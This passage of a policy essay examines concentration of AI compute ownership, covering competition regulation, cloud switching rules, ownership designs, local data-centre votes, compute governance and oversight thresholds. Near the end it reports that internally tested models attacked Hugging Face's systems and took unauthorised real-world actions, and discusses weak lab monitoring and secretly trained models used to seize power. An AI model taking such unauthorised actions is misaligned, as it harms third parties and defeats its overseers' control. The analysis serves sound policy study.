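The FTC's staff warned that such deals could affect other companies' access to chips and engineers. But they did not judge whether anyone had broken the law, and the study included no remedy. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, partly dissented, and Ferguson became the agency's chairman three days later. In August 2025, the law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still called the report's significance uncertain under the new administration.

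Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tried applying merger law to AI deals. It can review a deal only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another and the deal passes a size test. In 2024 it decided that neither Amazon's nor Google's investment in Anthropic qualified. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had influenced OpenAI since 2019 but had never gained control of it, so there was no new merger to review. Only Microsoft's hiring of Inflection AI's staff qualified, and the CMA cleared it because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

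Merger review has left these partnerships in place. Microsoft did give up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, but it did so in negotiations with OpenAI, which needed more machines than Microsoft would provide.

### The right to leave

Regulators have done more about the barriers to changing cloud provider. In July 2025, the CMA ended a long investigation of the British cloud market and found that competition was not working well, as the trade publication DCD reported in *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of spending on basic cloud infrastructure, and fewer than 1% of customers switched in a year. The low switching rate alone proves little, because satisfied customers also stay, but the CMA also found fees for moving data out, technical differences that forced customers to rewrite software,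 and higher charges for running Microsoft's software on rival clouds.

A 2024 law lets the CMA give "strategic market status" to a company with substantial and entrenched power in a digital market. The CMA can then impose rules specific to that company. The 2025 investigation recommended considering this for both Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, but the CMA started with Microsoft's business software. It opened the case on 14 May 2026 and on 16 October proposed giving Microsoft the status, according to the CMA's *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026). The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision.

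In *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*, Adshead (2026) counts 25 organisations in favour of the proposal. One of them, the Open Cloud Coalition, estimates that Microsoft's position costs the British public sector £60 million a year. Google belongs to that coalition and competes with Microsoft, so the figure needs an independent check.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority said in October 2026 that Amazon and Microsoft had cut their cloud switching fees but had to do more, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*. It kept the option of opening a full investigation, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026).

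The European Union legislated instead. Its Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and gives cloud customers a right to leave:

- The customer gives at most two months' notice.
- The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible.
- Until January 2027 the provider may charge no more than the move costs it. From 12 January 2027 it may charge nothing.
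- A provider of basic infrastructure must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results on the new service.

In early 2024, around the time the Act became law, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all dropped their fees for customers who leave completely. That is the clearest effect on prices so far. It is unknown whether more customers now switch. In November 2026 the CMA was still asking software developers how easily they could switch, with answers due on 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026).

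These rules help an ordinary business much more than a frontier developer. At 5 cents a gigabyte, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) out of a cloud costs $50,000. That bill might keep a small company from switching, but it is negligible for Anthropic, which has $475 billion or more in cloud commitments. Such commitments keep a frontier developer with its provider, and the Data Act still allows penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. Software written for Google's chips also needs work before it runs well on Nvidia's.

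The Data Act's switching rules protect only the customer's right to leave a provider. They wouldn't stop an owner from ending a lease, as SpaceX can with Anthropic, and they do little to help customers when chips are scarce.

### Equal terms

A duty to serve everyone on equal terms would limit an owner's freedom to choose its customers. The usual precedent is American railways, which gave secret discounts to favoured shippers in the nineteenth century. An 1887 law required them to charge reasonable rates and banned unjust discrimination between customers. Applied to data centres, the same principle would require owners to publish their prices and offer new chips through an open queue. An owner couldn't keep the newest machines for its own AI models or refuse a tenant for competing with those models.

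In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should come under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates "gatekeepers", the services that many businesses need to reach their customers. On 8 December 2026 it named both as the first cloud gatekeepers and gave them six months to comply, according to KBY Technologies' *EU Digital Markets Act*. Google's cloud wasn't part of the decision.

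Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, gatekeepers may not use their business customers' private data to compete with them or make it unreasonably hard to end a contract. The data rule could matter a great deal to an AI developer that rents from Amazon, because a cloud company can see how fast its customers are growing. But the Act's general duty to offer business users fair and non-discriminatory access covers only app stores, search engines and social networks, so the Act doesn't require Amazon to offer a rival the same chips at the same price as its own model team.

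Even a full duty of equal treatment would be hard to apply in a shortage, when the owner has to turn someone away and a regulator has to decide how to allocate capacity fairly. First come, first served would favour customers who reserved capacity years ago, and equal shares might leave nobody with enough connected chips for a large training run.

Internal prices are the other problem. Suppose a chip costs its owner $1.50 an hour and the owner charges everyone $2.50, including its own AI laboratory. A rival that needs 100 million chip-hours pays $250 million. The owner's laboratory pays the same, but $100 million of that is profit for another part of the company. The company as a whole has spent only $150 million, so it can afford to sell its AI model for less than the rival can.

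### Should clouds and models be separate businesses?

Some reformers conclude that a company should not be allowed to both run a cloud business and develop AI models. In 1906, the US Congress banned railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, largely because railways that owned coal mines were squeezing out independent mines. A similar rule for AI would require Google to sell or spin off either its cloud business or Google DeepMind.

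Two American law professors, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, have made the fullest case for treating AI like a utility. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they argue that several layers of the supply chain are already monopolies or oligopolies and tend to stay that way. Their proposals include separation, equal-access rules and publicly funded alternatives. They also want governments to act early. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), which opposes their view, summarises their argument that waiting would ignore harm already happening and let the leading companies grow into stronger opponents of regulation.

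Defenders of integration argue that combining the layers saves money. Google designs its chips, data centres and AI models to suit one another, and it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on most of its chips. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* accepts that integration lowers the cost of doing business between layers, but notes that it makes switching harder for customers who have adapted their data, security and staff skills to one company's products. Integration also helped to fund competition. The $20 billion in the FTC's study went to two developers that now rival their investors, and a strict separation rule might have prevented those investments.

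Goldstein and Salib argue against regulation on the grounds that competition between AI models is already strong. They say that a model as good as today's best costs a fraction as much to train six months later, so leaders can't charge high prices for long. They also say that user data matters less than it did, because developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning in environments their engineers build, and a bigger user base doesn't produce those environments. They also argue that some market power may be useful, since companies invest in new models partly for the profits that a temporary lead brings. They recommend doing nothing for now and consider price controls especially harmful.

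The first argument fits the evidence fairly well. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four to six months in 2026. But one figure used to support it, $294,000 for a well-known DeepSeek model, covers only the final stage of training. The base model cost DeepSeek several million dollars more, and neither figure includes buying the chips or running earlier experiments.

Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to the market for general-purpose models and deliberately leave out chips, cloud computing and integration between layers. Their argument is a good reply to price controls on chatbots, but it has little bearing on separation, because the case for separation depends on whether a cloud owner can squeeze the developers who rent from it. Fierce competition between models could even make the squeeze worse, since a developer with thin profits is less able to absorb higher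 rent. Goldstein and Salib do point out that integration can also add competition, as it did when Google developed its own chips to compete with Nvidia's.

Separation also wouldn't reduce the concentration of ownership. If Google spun off Google DeepMind, the remaining company would still own about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and Google DeepMind would become a tenant like Anthropic. The remaining company would no longer have a motive to mistreat its tenants, but it could still raise their rent.

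The rule would also need careful drafting. A ban on owning both chips and models would stop Anthropic from setting up the data centres it plans, so it would have to keep renting. A ban on training models while renting chips to competitors would apply to SpaceX but not to Anthropic. None of the FTC, the CMA and the European Commission had ordered either kind of separation by December 2026.

### Shares without votes, and votes without shares

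Another approach changes who owns the companies. A share normally gives its owner part of the profits and a vote, but companies can separate the two. *Shared Code*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public participation in technology, similarly distinguishes sharing AI's benefits from sharing its governance.

An investor that cannot vote its shares freely can profit from a company but not control it. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no votes and no board seat. In August 2025 the American government bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Taxpayers gain if Intel does well, but the stake gives the government no ordinary way to decide who gets Intel's chips.

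Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed something much larger in 2021. Big American companies would hand 2.5% of their value to a public fund every year, in shares, and the fund would distribute money and shares to all adults. After ten years the public would hold up to:

1 − 0.975^10 ≈ 22%

That could spread a lot of wealth, but it would spread much less power. More than 250 million people with a few shares each would rarely vote together, so a single investor with 10% could easily have more influence than they would.

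A shareholder can also have more control than its stake would suggest. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept about 26% of the shares but the right to appoint the whole board, while Microsoft had about 27% and no such right. A "golden share" goes further and gives its holder a veto over specified decisions with little or no claim on profits. The American government got one in US Steel in 2025. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests giving an outside body a golden share in an AI company so that the body could stop the company from abandoning its mission.

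Its main example of voting power for workers is Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave employees shares with ten votes each when it went public in 2021. It also cites Germany, where employees of large companies elect part of the supervisory board. For users and the public, it proposes councils of citizens and experts, possibly with a board seat.

The Collective Intelligence Project admits that employees with valuable shares may not act in the public interest. Events at OpenAI in November 2023 offer some evidence on this. After the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. The employees had no formal vote, but they had power because they were hard to replace. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that depended on the company's success.

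Shareholders can also vote only on what their company controls. If the public held half of Anthropic's votes, it could decide which models Anthropic releases, but SpaceX could still reclaim its data centres. To influence the terms for access to compute, the public would need votes in Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or contract rights like those the FTC found in the AI partnerships. Such rights can give one company a lot of influence over another without any votes.

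### Towns, water and power lines

Local governments can't regulate Google's contracts, but Google needs their permission to build. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres on 3 November 2026, and the side that wanted limits won 40. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and defeated 13 measures that favoured data centres.

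The 27 included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Eleven of the seventeen bans were in Ohio. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding. Such measures mostly reach the ballot in places where opponents have already organised, so the near-unanimity doesn't show that 98% of American towns would vote the same way.

Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, land and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). A town that bans data centres bans them no matter who owns them, so a university cooperative would need the same permission as Microsoft.

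Rules that apply only above a size threshold are easier on small owners. Bonatesta reports that voters in Grove City, Ohio, must now approve any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts or needs over half a million gallons of water daily. At the ratio Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's data centres, 20 megawatts would power about 18,000 H100-equivalents. Britain's Isambard-AI, with 5,448 chips, would fall well below the power limit, while each of Europe's planned gigafactories would exceed it.

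According to Stan (2026), in *Greenpeace*, Google got permission in 2024 for three air-cooled data centres near Charleroi, in the Belgian region of Wallonia. A year later it merged two of the buildings into a larger one and decided to cool the site with water from the river Sambre. It wanted 600 cubic metres an hour and would have returned less than a quarter of that. The regional administration approved the new plan in April 2026, but residents appealed, and the responsible minister revoked the permit in August, when the project was already under construction.

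Google appealed and kept building. Residents told Greenpeace about the work, and Greenpeace checked satellite images and asked the region to intervene. On 26 November, with about 300 workers on the site, the region ordered Google to stop. Google complied, according to *Google halts construction of Belgian data centre on authorities' order* (Kitson, 2026). *Google insists Belgian data centre works had been approved* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless maintained that the work was properly authorised. A court hearing is due on 7 January 2027.

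Whatever the court decides, Google will still own the site and can return to air cooling or build somewhere else. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that the largest buyers can often choose among jurisdictions, even when they are big enough to shape one region's electricity planning. The American votes may also leave companies free to build elsewhere. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026), a news digest that cites the trade press, reports that Duke Energy, a large utility, kept its $103 billion investment plan after the election. Senator Bernie Sanders and some newly elected Democrats called for a national moratorium, which companies couldn't avoid by moving to another county.

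Electricity rules may affect ownership more than building permits do, but in a way that favours the large companies reformers want to limit. Since 2025, large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio have had to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not. This protects households from paying for power lines built for projects that fail. Google can easily make such a commitment, but a young cloud company may struggle to find a lender to back it.

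Restrictions on building could also strengthen existing owners. If enough places refuse new data centres, the finished ones become scarcer, and tenants will pay more to stay in them. Palihapitiya expected that SpaceX would then cancel Anthropic's lease and double the price.

A town could instead grant a permit only in return for a share of the revenue or computing time for local schools and hospitals. Perry, Ohio, came closest in November, when it voted to require developers of very large data centres to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks. The guarantees protect Perry against losses, but do not give it a share in the data centres or a say in who uses them.

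## Whether spreading computing power weakens safety oversight

Competition law treats the small number of large owners as a problem, but people who worry mainly about dangerous AI often see it as an advantage, because governments need to watch only a few companies to oversee the most capable models. Spreading computing power across thousands of owners would reduce the largest companies' control over AI, but it might also make AI harder to regulate.

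### Why regulators look at chips

Sastry and colleagues set out the case for regulating AI through its hardware, or compute governance. It rests on four properties of computing power:

- It is detectable. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and in 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres of the size that trained GPT-4.
- It is excludable, since whoever holds a chip can refuse to run somebody's work on it.
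- It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed.
- It comes from very few firms, such as TSMC and ASML, so a government has few suppliers to deal with.

Sastry and colleagues rated the other ingredients of AI on the same four properties. Algorithms scored low on detectability and excludability, for example, and skilled people scored low on quantifiability. Only compute scored high on all four. A government could use compute to find out who is training large models, direct chips towards useful work, or stop a reckless project.

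A government could instead regulate only how people use finished models, but Sastry and colleagues think that would miss the worst risks. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so nobody can track every copy. A model can also do harm before its developer releases it, especially if it can access the developer's private code or its own weights.

The same properties give power to whoever holds the chips. Because access can be denied, a government can stop a dangerous training run, and SpaceX can end Anthropic's lease. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* cites the same four properties as evidence of the bottleneck that decentralised training is meant to remove. Sastry and colleagues accept that central authority over compute also carries serious risks. Officials could use it to suppress dissent, companies could capture the regulator, and hackers could attack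 any remote off-switch.

Musk has said that SpaceX could take back its machines if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. This would be a private version of compute governance, in which a competitor decides what counts as harm. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to set such conditions and cloud companies only to carry them out. They worried that a cloud company would be too lenient with a paying customer. A cloud company that also competes with its customer, as SpaceX does, could instead be too harsh.

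Their main safeguard is to leave small-scale computing alone. AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Rules could apply only to people who use enormous numbers of them. Sastry and colleagues assumed that an H100 does 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, works at 30% efficiency and rents for $5.60 an hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would then need:

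10^26 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 × 30% × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 94 million chip-hours, or about $520 million

Rents have fallen since 2024, but a run of that size is still far beyond a household or a cooperative like READ-COOP.

### What changes when training spreads out

Kryś and colleagues separate distributed training, where one company uses several sites, from decentralised training on many owners' machines. The difference matters even more to regulators than to competitors. Decentralised projects also vary, because most have an organiser and a true peer-to-peer network would not:

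| | One company, several sites | Many owners, one organiser | Many owners, no organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the training run | the company | the organiser | nobody obvious |
| Who can stop it | the company | usually the organiser | no single participant |
| Rules tied to large data centres | cover less | cover much less | cover very little |
| Limits on chip exports | still matter | still matter | still matter |

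Regulators still deal with the same companies when training is distributed. Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that fears about such training are overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier model, even if they spread the work over many sites. A regulator that tracks owners therefore loses little oversight when training moves to smaller data centres. Transformer adds that reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread across many machines, could change this.

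Decentralised training is harder to stop. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, but running it for millions of people still takes specialised chips, mostly in large data centres where a government can intervene. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network with no organiser might prevent such intervention in both training and running models. As of July 2025, no training system operated without an organiser, and a company was in charge of the later Covenant-72B run.

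More groups would also own capable models. Kryś and colleagues think this would matter most if the companies that now release open-weight models stopped doing so, because decentralised projects might then become the main source of models that nobody can restrict. They don't take a position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad overall, but they suggest comparing its dangers with what people can do using existing tools. If decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve, governments may not need to intervene.

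They also expect export controls to remain useful, because the new methods change where chips can be located but don't change how many a training run needs.

### What the current laws count

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, who must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required reports from developers above a compute threshold and from owners of very large clusters, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that these rules rely on companies' own figures, with no independent technical check. Cloud companies' billing records could already provide part of such a check. Identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of compute would need more work, mainly to coordinate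 providers.

California's SB 53 classifies AI developers by training compute and revenue. A frontier developer has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates. All frontier developers have some duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days, but only the large ones must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, also uses the $500 million threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*).

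None of the best-known attempts to train models outside the large companies comes near California's threshold, and all three are below Europe's:

| Training run | FLOP | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (over the internet) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Marin 535B (donated chips) | 2.7 × 10^24 | 27% | 2.7% |
| Apertus (public supercomputer) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | 6.3% |

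So for now, spreading computing power on this scale does not weaken these laws, but that could change fairly soon. If the largest decentralised run kept growing 5-fold a year from March 2026, it would pass the European threshold in early 2028 and the Californian one in mid-2029. At 20-fold a year, it would pass them in early and late 2027 respectively.

Better algorithms are a more immediate problem for the thresholds. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, even counting reinforcement learning, so they aren't frontier models by California's definition, though some set records. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if any of its models had passed the threshold, as its largest ones may have. But the requirement to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model wouldn't apply to the smaller ones.

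California could lower the threshold. Its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. But a threshold of 10^25 would bring public models under the law at only 1.6 times the compute used for Apertus. The revenue test would spare small developers the heaviest duties, but it would also spare a decentralised project with dangerous abilities and no income. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

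### One Western project or several

Some proposals would instead merge the leading American developers, or close all but one. A single project close to the government would then try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work. Davidson and Hadshar compared this with having several projects in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Davidson and Hadshar concluded that merging the West's AI projects into one would reduce racing within the West but might increase or reduce it between America and China. A company that fears a rival has a reason to cut corners on safety, and a single project would have no Western rival. It could also combine Western companies' chips to build a longer lead over China, giving it time to slow down when the technology became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a large bureaucracy might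 waste the extra chips. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies examine one another's models and publish safety research to look responsible.

Security was just as hard to judge. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get more help from government security agencies. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder and perhaps start earlier.

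The only clear conclusion was about concentration of power, which a single project would increase. Nobody outside the project would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The project could also keep its best models to itself without losing customers, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good models to survive. A small group might secretly train the project's models to serve the group's own interests and, in the worst case, use them to seize control of the government. A law could require the project to share access and submit to checks, but the project would grow more powerful and might ignore those requirements.

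Davidson and Hadshar's best guess was that centralising would do more harm than good, though they called the question very unclear. Their argument is weakest in what it assumes about government. They thought it "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of racing between several companies and expected the government to help secure all of them, but doubted that the same government could keep a single project under control. They listed this among the ways they could be wrong, and noted that good versions of both arrangements depend on the American government performing well.

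The answer also depends on how likely a disaster is. By one estimate, the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, is under 10%. Someone who thinks it is 50% might accept a dangerous concentration of power to have a project that can halt development.

A survey of experts gives some support to both sides. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over five years. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers and centralised power were among the five most severe. The experts gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, if nobody added new safeguards. With practical safeguards, their estimate for competition fell to 10% or less, but centralised power stayed above 10%. That fits Davidson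 and Hadshar's view that racing is easier to regulate than concentrated power. These estimates are opinions, though, and the experts couldn't test the safeguards they imagined.

### How competition worked in 2026

Rivalry doesn't always prevent restraint. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. Anthropic had just said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. So OpenAI slowed down without a promise that its main rival would do the same. But the delay was short, and on 1 September OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly.

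Companies still face strong pressure to keep going. Fortune (2026) reports that Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, told colleagues and the public that companies continue partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. A single project would remove part of that excuse, though its leaders could still cite competition from China.

A dispute with the American military earlier in the year showed another limit of competition. Anthropic refused the Defense Department on safety grounds, and the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks (Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026)). Having several developers allowed one to refuse and brought the disagreement into the open, but it didn't stop the department from getting what it wanted. It would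 probably have been harder for a single project that depended on the government to refuse.

### Restricting the strongest models

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few partners in April 2026, which gave them time to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI later planned a broad release of Astra but limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

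These restrictions are a compromise with people who want to spread AI widely and invest in defence. They argue that dangerous abilities will spread anyway, so society should use the time before then to prepare, for example by repairing software and watching for new diseases. Sastry and colleagues similarly suggest using the most powerful, well-regulated machines to build defences against AI that nobody can regulate. The time to prepare may be short, because Epoch AI found that open-weight models lag by six or seven months in hacking. If Mythos Preview was typical, that lag gave its partners until about October or November 2026.

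The company also chooses who gets this head start. Konwinski accepts that the dangers are real but objects to private companies deciding who can work at the frontier and what research they can do. He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could look for mistakes and correct them. This approach works well for aircraft flaws, which engineers can publish and fix, but less well for instructions that help someone make a weapon, because publishing them is dangerous in itself.

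Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are now discussing a bigger restriction, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on accounts from more than two dozen people. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some would keep frontier models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through selected products. Others want to stop training new ones. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

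Keeping a model inside a company makes it harder for outsiders to misuse, but does much less to protect against a model that its developer can't control. Fortune reports that models Anthropic and OpenAI were testing internally attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and took other unauthorised actions in the real world. Some of the year's most alarming incidents came from the best-funded and most closely watched developers. This shows that having few developers isn't enough to prevent such incidents, though it doesn't prove that smaller developers would be safer, because they didn't have models as strong.

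Internal-only models would further concentrate power. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, longer tasks and generating data, and that it had no plans to release it (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). The company described this as an ordinary part of research, and the improvement over its earlier models was modest. But if the gap grew, a developer could improve its next models using ones that its customers and critics had never seen.

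California's law partly covers this situation. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. But the summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it never makes available to others. State officials might therefore learn about a danger that the public and outside researchers couldn't check.

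### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give some outsiders access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

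A METR review from the same October shows why access matters, since a regulator that only counted chips could not have learned what METR did. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low that summer, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, METR came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

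Evaluators can do this work whoever owns the machines, so it doesn't require computing power to stay concentrated. But it gets harder as the number of developers grows, because few people have the necessary skills. The companies also invited these evaluators in and could end their access unless a law or contract prevented it.

### Wider use, with checks on the largest runs

Davidson and Hadshar suggest ways to get some of the benefits of both arrangements. A single project could do only the main training and safety testing, then give many private companies access to models nearly as capable as its best, which they would adapt and sell. Alternatively, several developers could keep competing but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Under both designs, more organizations would use advanced AI than control its development, and the results would depend on who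 runs the central project or approving body.

They also suggest requiring the leading developer to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as raw compute. The raw compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a tenfold gap equals about 17 months of growth, or less once better algorithms are included. Rivals could stay within reach of the leader without getting its newest model, but every company that bought the weights would have to protect them from theft.

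Sastry and colleagues describe a stricter option, in which chips would start a very large training run only after several parties had approved it with digital signatures. Nuclear weapons have locks that work on the same principle. The parties might include a regulator, an independent auditor and an international body, so no owner or government could go ahead alone. But each party could block useful work and would need to see some of a company's secrets to make a sensible decision.

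Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* starts from Ostrom's idea of nested layers of governance. Governments would handle the security of frontier models and limit dangerous abilities. Professional bodies, universities and insurers would decide how people use AI in their own fields, so cancer doctors, for example, would judge tools for treating cancer. A company would have to satisfy many institutions, which are harder to capture than one regulator. Cosmos Institute concedes that a few laboratories would still control the frontier models. One reader objected that some professions would call a safe tool dangerous to protect their jobs.

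Europe's planned gigafactories would be a good place to try a rule based on the size of a training run. One of the larger sites, with 100,000 chips each about as powerful as 2.5 H100s, could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days at 40% efficiency. A start-up using 1% of the site would need more than three years. The operators could therefore let thousands of small users work without special checks and seek outside approval only when one customer wanted a large part of the site for weeks.
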